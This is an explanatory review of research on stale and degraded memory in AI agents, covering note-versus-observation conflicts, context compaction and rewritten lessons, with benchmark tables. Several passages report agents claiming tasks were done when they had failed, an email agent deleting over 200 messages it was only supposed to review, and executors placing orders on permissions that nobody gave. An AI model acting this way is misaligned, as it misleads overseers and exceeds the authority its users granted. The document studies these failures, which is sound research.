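A note can contradict another note, something the agent has just observed, or what the model learned in training. Researchers studied conflicts with training first. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in the passages a model read before answering. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie and colleagues, 2024) elicited what a model had learned in training, then gave it invented evidence that contradicted it. According to *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026), this work established that text in the prompt can override trained knowledge, more easily in some models than in others. The copy probability that Chen and colleagues measured also fell when a model had learned the fact well.

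An agent can't resolve most conflicts about its own notes, such as the one on order 17, using what its model learned in training. Even for public facts, that knowledge may help little. When Murshed asked two models about facts that had changed and gave them no store to read, they got only 9 and 24 percent right.

An agent should also resolve the three conflicts differently. It should usually trust a note about the shop over its trained knowledge, and a newer note over an older one. It should trust a fresh observation over almost any note about the same thing, if it can read the observation correctly.

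### When the observation is already in view

Hu and Ramachandran gave models prompts that contained both an outdated note and the current value. In one scenario, the note listed Room A for a meeting and the calendar listed Room B. The calendar entry was fixed text in the prompt, so the model didn't have to call a tool. The smallest of the four Qwen3 models tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the outdated note 19 percent of the time. The other three, with up to 8 billion parameters, almost never did.

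That changed when the researchers made the note look more current, for example by dating it as little as one day after the calendar entry. At the most misleading setting, the smallest model followed the note 63 percent of the time and the largest 100 percent. The larger models read dates more accurately, which may be why the false date misled them more. Some memory stores create false dates by accident, as a version of Mem0 did in Deng and colleagues' sample.

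*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested agents on FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses an icy grid and dies if they step into a hole. Each agent had 64 notes, each marking one square as safe or dangerous. Sun and Zhang then changed clusters of squares, which made about nine notes wrong. At every step the agent also received the true current grid as text, so the notes could only repeat or contradict what it saw. The table shows how often the agents died.

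| Model | No notes | All notes | Notes after one self-check | Notes after a check in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 74% | 66% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 50% | 35% | 31% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2% | 22% | 10% | 10% |

In the self-check, the model compared all 64 notes with the grid at once and dropped those it judged wrong. Comparing ten at a time worked much better for GPT-4o. Agents with unchecked notes tended to die early. GPT-4o died after 8.5 steps on average, compared with 14.5 for a successful crossing, which suggests that it walked straight into the holes because of the notes.

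GPT-4o sometimes stepped into a hole even after the filter had correctly removed the note that marked the square as safe. Giving it a perfect list of the outdated notes did not clearly improve on its own batch check.

Believing the notes can also be the better choice. When the grid came as a picture, GLM-5.1 flagged deadly false notes and true "safe" notes at almost the same rate, 4.5 and 5.0 percent, so its flags did not help tell them apart. In a small test with fewer changed squares, it reached the goal in 7 of 30 runs with all its notes and in none without them. Most of the notes were still true, and GLM could not read the picture reliably. Qwen, which could read it reliably, did slightly worse with the notes, reaching the goal in 26 runs with them and 29 without.

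### When the agent has to look

An agent usually has to call a tool to learn the current state, as the *Vending-Bench* models should have done before assuming that their orders had arrived. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents check when a tool changes without warning. An agent first schedules an event and lists the participants in a field called `attendees`. The service then renames the field to `guests`, and the user asks for another event. If the agent writes `attendees` again, the service accepts the call but stores an event without participants. The agent can find the new name in the documentation, and it can read the stored event to see that the participants are missing.

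The table covers changes of this kind, including some where a number's meaning changes but its range stays the same. When the service had not changed, every model succeeded every time.

| Model | Success with no earlier task | Success with outdated experience | Read the stored result | Success when told to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 98% | 70% | 53% | 98% |
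| Inkling | 88% | 38% | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90% | 35% | 0% | 83% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 100% | 25% | 23% | 82% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 92% | 5% | 0% | 81% |

Qwen repeated the outdated call in 88 percent of runs and still succeeded in all of them, because it read the result each time and corrected it. Across the six models, 94 of the 97 runs that repeated the old call and then read the result succeeded, while 183 of the 184 that repeated it without reading the result failed. This is the best evidence that an agent can keep a false belief in memory without harm if it checks the outcome. With complete documentation, agents ended 347 of 348 failed runs by reporting that the task was done.

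Earlier success seems to have stopped the agents from checking the documentation. When only the documentation listed the fields, every agent without experience searched it before writing, but at most 6 percent of agents with experience did, whether that experience was valid or outdated. Even when the tool definition in their context window showed the new field or value, agents with experience used the old one in 69 percent of runs.

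Xu and colleagues gave the agents tasks that they could hardly do without information from the earlier task. When their experience was outdated, success depended on the form of the memory. It was 47 percent if the earlier conversation was still in the context window, 61 percent with a saved script and a note, 72 percent with a memory file, and 76 percent with retrieved notes. With repetition, success fell from 46 percent after one earlier task in the conversation to 33 percent after three and 26 percent after ten.

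Memory can also help an agent give up an old belief. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes which tool each command refers to and counts calls that use an outdated command. Adding a persistent memory cut these calls from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B and from 0.93 to 0.44 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but raised them from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Noticing a change that nobody announces

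In *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), one model averaged about 55 percent over three tests, only one of which measures whether a model notices that a memory has been invalidated. But Chen and colleagues give this average as the rate at which the best models notice an invalidated memory. The new evidence in these tests is something a user mentions in conversation, not a tool result.

Chao and colleagues wrote 400 cases in which a user's new remark makes an old memory invalid, but nobody tells the assistant so. In half of them, the remark concerns the same fact as the memory, such as where the user lives. In the other half, it changes something else that makes the memory invalid. For example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions a broken leg months later. They asked three questions about each case. In this example, the questions were whether the user still cycles to work, how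 to maintain the bike that the user rides every day, and what commute to plan for this week. The table averages the results for the last two questions over both halves.

| Model | Notices, same fact | Notices, indirect change | Rejects the false premise | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 69% | 22% | 63% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 42% | 4% | 31% | 31% |
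| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 25% | 2% | 33% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 9% | 2% | 23% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36% | 22% | 1% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 21% | 9% | 1% | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 10% | 0% | 6% | 9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 11% | 6% | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 6% | 0% | 2% | 3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually noticed the change when asked about it directly. It did much worse when the question was worded as if the old fact were still true, and an agent's own plans are often worded this way. For example, an agent that asks itself which shelf the cans should go on has already assumed that they arrived.

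Better retrieval would not have fixed this. LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems tested, found the new evidence for 77.5 percent of the direct questions, but it still answered 56 percent of the questions wrong where it had found the evidence. When Chao and colleagues' own prototype stores new evidence, it decides which old memories that evidence invalidates. With GPT-4o mini as its language model, the prototype scored 68 percent overall, mostly because it rejected false premises, but it acted on the change in only 38 percent of cases.

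### Labels and authorship

Hu and Ramachandran showed models the same wrong text, presented as a memory, a document or an earlier message. The smallest model followed the text 31 percent of the time when it was presented as a memory, 62 percent as a document and 22 percent as an earlier message. The largest model followed it at most 3 percent of the time in any form. Calling the text a memory therefore did not make models trust it more than a document. This is only indirect evidence about whether models trust their own notes, since the label did not indicate that the model had written the text.

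Labeling text as notes can make an agent less likely to follow it when it is outdated. Removing the heading that marked the outdated text as notes made all four models follow it 23 to 39 percentage points more often. Attributing the text to an official source added only 11 to 14 points.

Xu and colleagues compared histories the agent had produced itself with histories they had written for it. When the experience was outdated, agents succeeded 46 percent of the time with their own history and 88 percent with a hand-written one. But the hand-written history included a step that read back the stored result, and the agents copied that step. Without it, success fell to 58 percent, so most of the gap came from that step rather than from who wrote the history.

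### Instructions to check before acting

An instruction works only if the agent follows it at the right moment. Xu and colleagues used the system prompt, which sets instructions for the whole conversation, to tell agents to read the documentation before changing anything. The agents did so in 98 percent of earlier tasks but only 4 percent of final tasks, and success fell from 46 to 29 percent. Placing the same instruction next to the final request raised success to 99 percent, but it barely helped when the documentation did not explain what a number meant.

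Telling agents to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch was more robust. This instruction raised success from 46 to 91 percent with complete documentation and from 23 to 69 percent with incomplete documentation. However, it required more than twice as many model calls as valid experience did. In another test, the service returned the stored object after every write, which raised success from 45 to 79 percent. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received an object that showed the error and did nothing about it.

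In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six inherited notes but let them look up the sources of only two. One note recorded that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and must not be repeated, but a newer record had withdrawn the ban. Six Claude and GPT models looked up this note's source in 20 percent of episodes, compared with the 33 percent expected from picking two notes at random. In 77 percent of the episodes where the ban had been withdrawn, the agents made the decision that fitted the old note.

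All 32 agents that looked up the withdrawn ban followed the new record. When Nakayashiki assigned one of the two lookups to that note, decisions that fitted the new record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The archive showed the correction explicitly, whereas the models in *STALE* had to infer it, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

Telling agents in one sentence to prefer notes that limit a possible action worked almost as well as choosing the right note for them. Showing them the date of each note's latest source record did not clearly change what they checked.

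### True notes that agents ignore

An agent that distrusts its notes can also miss correct information. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the correct current value was among the retrieved notes in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. In the other 25, it may have overlooked the value rather than rejected it, but either way the note didn't help. *TRACE* (2026) therefore separately scores how often a valid memory remains available and how often the system withholds an invalid one. An agent that ignored all its notes would get a perfect score on the second measure and zero on the first.

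Checking avoids this choice but takes time and money. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that the need for a check depends on the planned action as well as the note. In the simplest case, let *p* be the chance that the note is false, *L* the loss if the agent acts on a false note, and *c* the cost of a check that always reveals the truth. Checking pays if

$$pL > c$$

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the note "Order 17 has arrived" is false, and checking the stockroom costs $1. If a broken promise to a customer would cost $40, the expected loss from not checking is $4, so the agent should check. If the agent is only mentioning the order in a daily summary, where a mistake costs $2, the expected loss is 20 cents, so it should not check.

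The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that memory systems seldom have a separate step for validating a record, so the model usually makes this judgement. The model may be a poor judge of *p*. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, agents cited their earlier task as a reason to proceed about equally often whether it was out of date or still valid.

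## Summaries written from earlier summaries

After compaction, the model works from a summary alone, so it can no longer check claims against the older records. It later uses that summary to write the next one.

### How compaction works

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the steps in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent:

1. The program counts the tokens in the conversation and starts compaction at a threshold below the window's limit.
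2. It sends the whole conversation to the language model with a fixed prompt that asks for a summary.
3. The summary replaces the conversation, and the agent continues from there.
4. At the next compaction, the text to be summarized already includes the earlier summary.

Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Goose and Cursor also build each summary on the last. This can happen even with a large context window, because many programs compact well before the window is full to avoid context rot, according to *Slipstream* (2026).

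Agents often keep the full conversation in storage, so a program could write each summary from the original text. Tirmazi and colleagues explain that this would be slow and expensive. With Claude Fable 5, turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes. But they assume a new summary for every request, and going back to the original text only occasionally would cost much less.

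### When the summary is the only account

Suppose the shop agent's window fills up on Monday night and again on Tuesday night. With invented summaries, the account of order 17 might change like this:

| Stage | What the model can read | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, before compaction | The supplier's email ("expected Monday") and the note "Order 17 has arrived" | Comparing the two |
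| After the first summary | "Order 17 has arrived, according to the supplier's email" | Opening the email again |
| After the second summary | "Order 17 arrived on Monday. The restocking tool is broken." | A new observation, or a search of the stored log |

The first compaction removes the email's wording from the context window, leaving the error as the only account. The second summary also drops the source, so the context window no longer contains a hint about where to check.

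An agent that had counted the cans in the stockroom could have written the same sentence, "Order 17 arrived on Monday." *KVMem* (2026) states more generally that if two different histories produce the same summary, the model can't tell from the summary which one happened. The model also has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. On Monday night the email's exact wording seems unimportant because the order appears settled.

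### Ten rewrites

Suppose a summary contains a false claim and a true detail that qualifies it, such as "according to the supplier's email". Each rewrite keeps the claim with probability *p* and the detail with probability *q*, independently of each other, and nothing restores what a rewrite has dropped. After *n* rewrites, the chance that only the false claim remains is

$$P_n = p^n\,(1-q^n)$$

The table gives the results after ten rewrites.

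| *p* | *q* | Only the false claim remains | Both remain | The false claim is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 9% | 82% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 81% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 24% | 36% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 53% | 6% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 10% | 1% | 89% |

With *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.80, the chance that the summary contains the false claim without the detail is 19 percent after one rewrite and slightly more than 50 percent after ten. It falls to 35 percent after twenty, because by then the claim has often disappeared too. But the longer a false claim stays in the summary, the more likely it is to look certain. Of the false claims that survive ten rewrites, 89 percent have lost the detail, and of those that survive twenty, 99 percent have.

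Real rewrites are not independent in this way. A model might keep the detail and use it to correct the claim, or it might drop the whole topic at once.

### What drops out first

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tracked whether three rules survived repeated compaction. Their agents had to recreate existing programs and were not allowed to copy the original, base their work on it or use the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

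A constant *q* doesn't fit these figures. If every rewrite had lost the same share of the remaining rules as the first, only 3 percent would have been left after ten rewrites, but 36 percent remained. One reason may be that the average combines very different models. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out only 0.51. Models that leave out more rules may also compact more often, which could explain some of the rise.

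In 44 real programming sessions, 81 percent of the users' instructions survived the next compaction. The summaries lost 6 percent of instructions about what to build, 36 percent of those about how to work, and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. "Check the stockroom before you record an arrival" is an instruction about how to work, so the rule that would prevent the false entry is more likely to be lost than an instruction about what to build. Salle and colleagues suggest that models keep the information needed to continue the task but may drop information needed to do it correctly.

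*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which only 17 percent of user constraints survived. Salle and colleagues note that the test used mostly open models with smaller context windows, which may explain part of the gap. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and pinning them preserved most.

Facts lose their qualifications too. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compression discards exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions first. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests of consolidation in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use.

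A program can instead replace old tool results with placeholders and leave the rest of the conversation as it was. On a set of programming tasks, this method solved as many problems as summarizing did, at lower cost. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* infers that rewriting, not shortening, causes the loss of constraints. But Salle and colleagues point out that both methods in that comparison kept the original task prompt, so neither could have lost the rules in it. Placeholders do make facts easier to check. In the version Salle and colleagues used, the agent still sees which tool it called and with what input, so it knows what it can look up again.

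### Measuring which errors survive

Choi and colleagues, whose agent's memory kept recording an unknown substance in an empty pot, use the term "self-consistency bias" for the persistence of a false claim from one memory to the next. They argue that researchers have to measure this bias (*p* in the calculation above) together with the share of valid facts that the memory keeps (*q*).

They give no rate for either measure. In the run with the pot, they compared two claims with what the agent observed and labelled each claim consistent, contradicted, ambiguous or omitted at every update. Labelling every update distinguishes errors that persist from errors that return after a correction and errors that merely disappear.

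Their larger experiment tested ways to train a small model that rewrites a memory of at most 150 tokens after each step. One method penalized the model when a change to the old memory had too much effect on its internal representation of the new one, which should weaken inherited errors. On unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments, this penalty raised the average score from 45.2 to 48.6. Training the model to predict progress on the task raised the score to 49.0, while training it to match the meaning of a reference memory lowered the score to 40.9. Because the same model also chose the actions, these scores don't show whether the memories became more accurate.

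### Permissions that nobody gave

An email agent's owner had told it to ask before acting. In February 2026, compaction removed this instruction, and the agent then deleted more than 200 messages that it was only supposed to review. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites this case and presents EAL-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether permissions that nobody gave appear in an agent's memory.

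One model, the writer, reads the history of an organization in 5 to 18 blocks and keeps a memory of the permissions in force. A second model, the executor, receives only that memory and a request, and decides whether to carry out the request. A hidden program uses the real permissions to determine whether the request was allowed. Requests come in pairs that differ in one detail, which makes one allowed and the other not, so an executor that refuses everything also scores badly.

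In one case, a buyer is allowed to order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, and an amendment then limits the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing record lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". Although this listing doesn't change what the buyer is allowed to order, the writer adds refreshments to the stored permission, and the executor places a $6,000 order for them.

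The table averages results for purchasing, cybersecurity and finance, with seven writers and two executors.

| Form of memory | Written from | Unauthorized requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | The full history at once | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text | The previous memory and each new block | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records | The full history at once | 0.8% | 95.9% |
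| Structured records | The previous memory and each new block | 27.7% | 94.5% |

The histories, models and size limits were the same, so this is strong evidence that repeatedly updating a memory causes errors beyond those caused by shortening it. Structured records did worst under repeated updates. Adding a free-text notes field roughly halved their error rate to 14.7 percent, perhaps because the fixed fields had no place for context, but the benefit depended on the writer.

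In finance, the structured memory wrongly permitted 45.4 percent of the unauthorized requests. Across the three fields, executors acted on false permissions in 99.0 percent of trials. When Cerruti and colleagues replaced the faulty memory with an exact one, executors carried out the unauthorized request in only 1 of 390 trials. Using the other executor made almost no difference.

Some false permissions arose when the writer mistook a repeated mention of an old permission for a new permission. In test histories without such mentions, 0.5 percent of unauthorized requests appeared permitted, compared with 17.5 percent in histories with two. Other false permissions arose when the writer failed to save a real change, so an old permission still appeared to apply.

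Cerruti and colleagues also counted how often errors of any kind entered and left the structured memories. These counts imply that an update introduced an error into an accurate memory about 20 percent of the time and made a faulty one accurate about 8 percent of the time. With these rates, Yang and colleagues' replacement formula gives

$$p^* = \frac{0.20}{0.20+0.08} \approx 0.71$$

At the end of the histories, 72 percent of the memories were faulty, which agrees with the rates. Because the rates come from the same runs, this agreement doesn't show that they can predict new results, but it suggests that most memories end up with some error if updates continue. Most of these errors were not dangerous, and only 7 percent of the saved memories contained one that widened a permission.

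### What the safeguards cost

Cerruti and colleagues tested four safeguards on the structured records that writers updated repeatedly. The first two rows show results pooled across all requests, and the last two show averages across the three fields.

| Safeguard | Unauthorized requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a permission only if every source it cites had the authority to grant it | 23.5% → 7.3% | 93.1% → 53.2% |
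| Have the writer list changes, and let ordinary code update the memory | 23.4% → 9.3% | 93.0% → 68.6% |
| Tell the writer to record only permissions from an authorized approver | 27.7% → 13.5% | 94.5% → 92.2% |
| Rebuild the memory from the full history every three blocks | 27.7% → 4.3% | 94.5% → 96.0% |

The source check deleted valid permissions if they also cited a colleague who lacked authority. The instruction to the writer helped in purchasing and finance but nearly doubled the rate of unauthorized actions in cybersecurity, from 10.5 to 20.4 percent, because more updates failed to save.

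Rebuilding worked best but required up to three times as much input text for the writer. The benefit can also disappear quickly. In one purchasing test, the rate was 2.5 percent when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1 percent when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

Giving the executor the whole history instead of a memory was not reliably safer. With the whole history, it carried out none of the unauthorized requests in purchasing, but 13 percent of them in finance and 34 percent in cybersecurity. A summary written once from the original text can therefore be easier to follow correctly than the text itself.

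The agent's own log can also distort its memory. When Cerruti and colleagues fed the executor's decisions back to the writer, the writer created 171 permission records based only on those log lines, compared with 4 when the updates had neutral content. After three rounds, the share of legitimate requests carried out was 14 points lower than with neutral updates, while unauthorized actions rose by less than 3 points.

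All the histories were synthetic, and the study did not test the leading commercial models, so the rates may differ in deployed agents.

### Whether anyone can check the log

Developers' documentation shows that production agents differ in what information they keep when they summarize and in who can inspect it. Anthropic's *Compaction* (May 2026 version) gives a default threshold of 150,000 tokens for summarizing. The default prompt instructs the model to record anything helpful, including the current state, next steps and lessons learned, but does not mention sources, dates or doubts. Developers can replace this prompt. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also describes a newer option that keeps recent messages word for word.

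Claude Code also goes back to some of the original material after compaction. It rereads up to five recently used files, according to Anthropic's documentation, and reloads the main file of project instructions. Rules that it loaded only for particular files are summarized with everything else.

Codex keeps the user's messages word for word and removes the agent's replies and tool results, according to the blog post *Shedding Heavy Memories* (2026). This keeps the user's instructions intact, but it would remove the supplier's email if the agent had read it through a tool.

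A person can read Anthropic's summaries and look for false claims. OpenAI's compaction service instead returns an encrypted item that the company says is not meant for people to interpret. According to its documentation, OpenClaw, an agent program that can run on Codex, cannot show a readable summary or a list of what Codex kept.

The full log usually remains available for a while. Claude Code saves each session in a file on the user's computer, according to the blog post *Anatomy of a Claude Code session*. By default, it deletes the file after 30 days, according to the unofficial notes *How Sessions Work*. An agent that runs a shop for months could therefore keep a false claim in its summary after the evidence against it has been deleted.

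Access to the log may not be enough either. Salle and colleagues saved the full conversation to disk before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. No model's scores clearly improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The scores don't measure whether the agents corrected false claims, but an agent that reads "Order 17 arrived on Monday" has little reason to open the log. In EAL-Bench, the program reread the history on a fixed schedule, so the rebuilds didn't depend on the agent's doubts.

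## Lessons rewritten across many tasks

An agent writes lessons for situations it has not met yet, so an error in a lesson can spread to other tasks, while an error in a summary stays within one run. After order 17, the shop agent might write "Count the cans before recording a delivery", which would help with every later order. It might also write "The restocking tool is unreliable", and a mistake about one Tuesday would then affect how it restocks all year.

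Agents also revise their lessons as they finish more tasks. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tests how this affects the lessons. Most of its records show successful attempts or correct solutions, so when performance falls, the likely cause is the rewriting, not the records. The tasks include household chores in ALFWorld (a simulated home described in text), purchases in WebShop (a simulated online shop), errands in AppWorld (a set of simulated apps such as email), science experiments in ScienceWorld, and puzzles.

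### The same records in one pass or in a stream

The researchers gave a model the same records in three ways. In the one-pass condition, the model wrote lessons from the whole collection at once. In the grouped condition, it wrote lessons separately for each type of task, and the program joined the results. In the streamed condition, it received the records in batches and revised its lessons after each batch, as an agent must when it learns from its own work.

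On ALFWorld, success rates were 17 to 38 percentage points lower with streamed lessons than with one-pass lessons. Grouping by task type worked better than pooling all types, and streamed lessons got worse faster when a batch mixed several types.

Streamed lessons usually helped at first. On ScienceWorld, with four records per batch, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined through the hundredth, sometimes falling below the score without memory. On WebShop, Agent Workflow Memory, a method that turns records into step-by-step procedures, scored 0.64 with procedures drawn from 8 examples. With procedures drawn from 128 examples, it scored 0.20, the same as without memory.

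Starting with good lessons did not prevent the decline. GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons from 768 successful ALFWorld attempts, and the much weaker GPT-5-nano then revised them 200 times. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 test tasks with the original lessons but 22 with the final version, only three more than without memory. Two smaller models did best after 20 revisions, completing 35 tasks each, then fell to 15 and 16, about the same as without memory.

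### Puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved

Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The team chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model then went through them ten times, and it could see the correct solution when it revised its lessons after each puzzle. With the resulting lessons, it solved only 10 of the 19, compared with 18 or 19 when it used lessons from a single pass.

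The paper's abstract gives 54 percent as GPT-5.4's failure rate on the puzzles, while the main text gives it as the accuracy. The main text is right, or nearly so, because GPT-5.4 solved 10 of the 19 puzzles (53 percent) and failed on the other 47 percent.

A case study with 19 puzzles and ten rounds shows how this can happen. At the end, the memory contained one lesson, which was to find a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. One new puzzle only required erasing every object of a certain colour. GPT-5.4 looked for a frame anyway and produced an empty grid. It got none of the ten test grids right, though it got all ten right without memory.

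The team repeated the main experiment ten times. Accuracy averaged 55.8 percent with streamed lessons and 70.0 percent with one-pass lessons, a gap of about 14 points, which was much smaller than in the first run. Some of the fall from 100 percent was to be expected, because the team had picked puzzles GPT-5.4 had just solved, and a few of those successes were probably lucky.

A larger set of 33 puzzles mostly avoids this problem, because GPT-5.4 had solved each one in at least five of ten runs without memory.

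| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Streamed lessons, first round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Streamed lessons, tenth round | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After the first round, the average had hardly changed, but GPT-5.4 never solved 11 of the puzzles, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83 percent of the time. The lessons made some puzzles easier and others nearly impossible, which the average doesn't show. Bad luck can't explain the unsolved puzzles, since a model with a 50 percent chance of solving a puzzle has only about a one in a thousand chance of failing it ten times in a row.

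### Newer models

Four newer models managed their own lessons through OpenCode, a programming agent that let them inspect, revise and delete entries. The table shows their accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

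The fall from the best point, which the paper emphasizes, exaggerates the decline because the best of several results is partly luck. GPT-5.5's best was only one puzzle above its score without memory. Comparing the first and last columns is safer. After 400 updates, two models did worse than without memory, one did the same and one did better.

A long prompt is not the main cause. When the team padded prompts with irrelevant puzzles to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points.

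### How good records become bad lessons

One cause is wrong grouping, in which the model draws a single lesson from tasks that need different methods. The puzzles came from six families, each with its own rule for which objects to change. In one run of 250 puzzles, both lessons left at the end were about keeping the most common shape. GPT-5.4 then applied this rule to a puzzle that required keeping the largest object, and its score fell from ten out of ten test grids to two.

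The model can tell the families apart. When it was allowed to keep complete solutions instead of writing lessons, it kept examples from all six families, but only after 71 updates. When it had to write lessons after every batch, it often combined families before it had seen enough examples of each.

Repeated rewriting can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. In ALFWorld, turning on the desk lamp helps when the task is to examine something under the lamp, as in 8 of the 48 test tasks. After 200 revisions by GPT-5-nano, 21 of the 38 lessons contained an instruction to always turn on the lamp. The revisions had also removed useful advice about the difference between heating and cooling.

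A lesson can also keep its score after edits have removed its original content. In ExpeL, a method that counts votes for each lesson, one lesson began as specific advice about examining one object with another. Repeated edits turned it into advice to "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which is too general to be useful. It had 99 votes by then, many of them given to earlier wordings.

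The third cause is overfitting to a narrow stream of tasks. When the team repeatedly gave a model puzzles from one family, its lessons came to fit those particular puzzles. Accuracy held up on exact repeats but fell sharply on simple variations. In ALFWorld, one lesson was to put a heated mug in the cabinet, although other tasks of that type have other destinations.

Failed attempts can produce lessons that were never true. Researchers showed GPT-5.4 its failed attempts as well as its successful ones, expecting it to remove bad lessons. Instead, it treated a recurring fragment of faulty code as a deliberate rule. Two of its five final lessons described this rule, which applied to none of the puzzles.

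To see how much harm one lesson can do, the team removed one of eight procedures for WebShop, an instruction to keep turning pages until a suitable product appeared. It didn't define "suitable" or include a rule for when to stop. All 128 records used to write the eight procedures showed perfect purchases. Without the instruction, perfect purchases rose from 7 to 14 out of 50 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 18 to 23 for GPT-5-mini. Each test ran only once, so the smaller gain could be due to chance, but both models also turned less than half as many pages.

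### Which part of the update does the damage

The team also restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its lessons after each puzzle. The table shows its accuracy on 50 unseen puzzles after 400 updates. Without memory, it solved 38.6 percent.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
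| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the correct programs, with no lessons | 76.6% |

These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that in-place rewriting is the most damaging single step. Forbidding it while still showing the model the old lessons gained 6.8 points, which is no more than the standard deviation of the 43.2 percent result over ten runs. Hiding the old lessons gained another 20 points. The larger problem seems to be that the model bases new lessons on old ones, as Chen and colleagues' agents did with answers.

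Hiding the old lessons is impractical, however. With eight puzzles per batch, the model stored nearly five times as many lessons because it could not see those it had already written, and they eventually overflowed the context window. After 100 updates, accuracy was also lower than when the model could see the old lessons.

The paper attributes the remaining gap, between 70.0 and 76.6 percent, to information the model loses when it first writes a lesson. Another explanation is that programs are more useful than prose for these puzzles. Correct solutions described in words, with no lessons drawn from them, gave 70.4 percent, almost the same as the best lessons.

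Updating the lessons less often helped. Accuracy after the full stream was 59.0 percent when the model saw 32 puzzles at a time, compared with 43.2 percent when it saw one. Distrusting the lessons also helped. With badly degraded lessons, a prompt found by automatic search raised accuracy from 47.9 to 66.3 percent, and it included an instruction to treat any lesson as a tentative hint.

### Context collapse and incremental edits

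A model that rewrites all its lessons at once can also lose most of them in one step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this context collapse. Its example comes from Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites a whole document of lessons after each task. On AppWorld, the document had 18,282 tokens at step 60, and accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite shrank it to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the model scored without lessons.

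The same thing happened in ALFWorld when GPT-5-nano merged 50 lessons into one in a single update. Three Qwen models then completed 6 to 13 fewer of the 48 tasks, though still more than they did without memory.

Zhang and colleagues propose ACE, which replaces full rewrites with small edits to a list, called a playbook:

1. The agent attempts a task and marks which items in the playbook helped or misled it.
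2. The language model reviews the attempt and draws lessons from it.
3. The model turns those lessons into a few new items.
4. Ordinary code adds the items to the playbook and updates the counts of how often each item helped or did harm.

The model never rewrites the whole playbook, so it can't shrink the playbook to a paragraph. But the program removes items with nearly identical embeddings, so it could delete a correction as a duplicate.

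When agents learned during the AppWorld test itself, ACE averaged 56.1 percent, Dynamic Cheatsheet 51.9 percent and an agent without lessons 42.4 percent. ACE also reviews attempts in a separate step, so incremental edits may not account for its whole lead. Its results also depend on feedback. In AppWorld, an agent can see whether its code ran, but on a test of labelling figures in financial reports, with no correct answers to learn from, ACE lowered accuracy from 70.7 to 67.3 percent.

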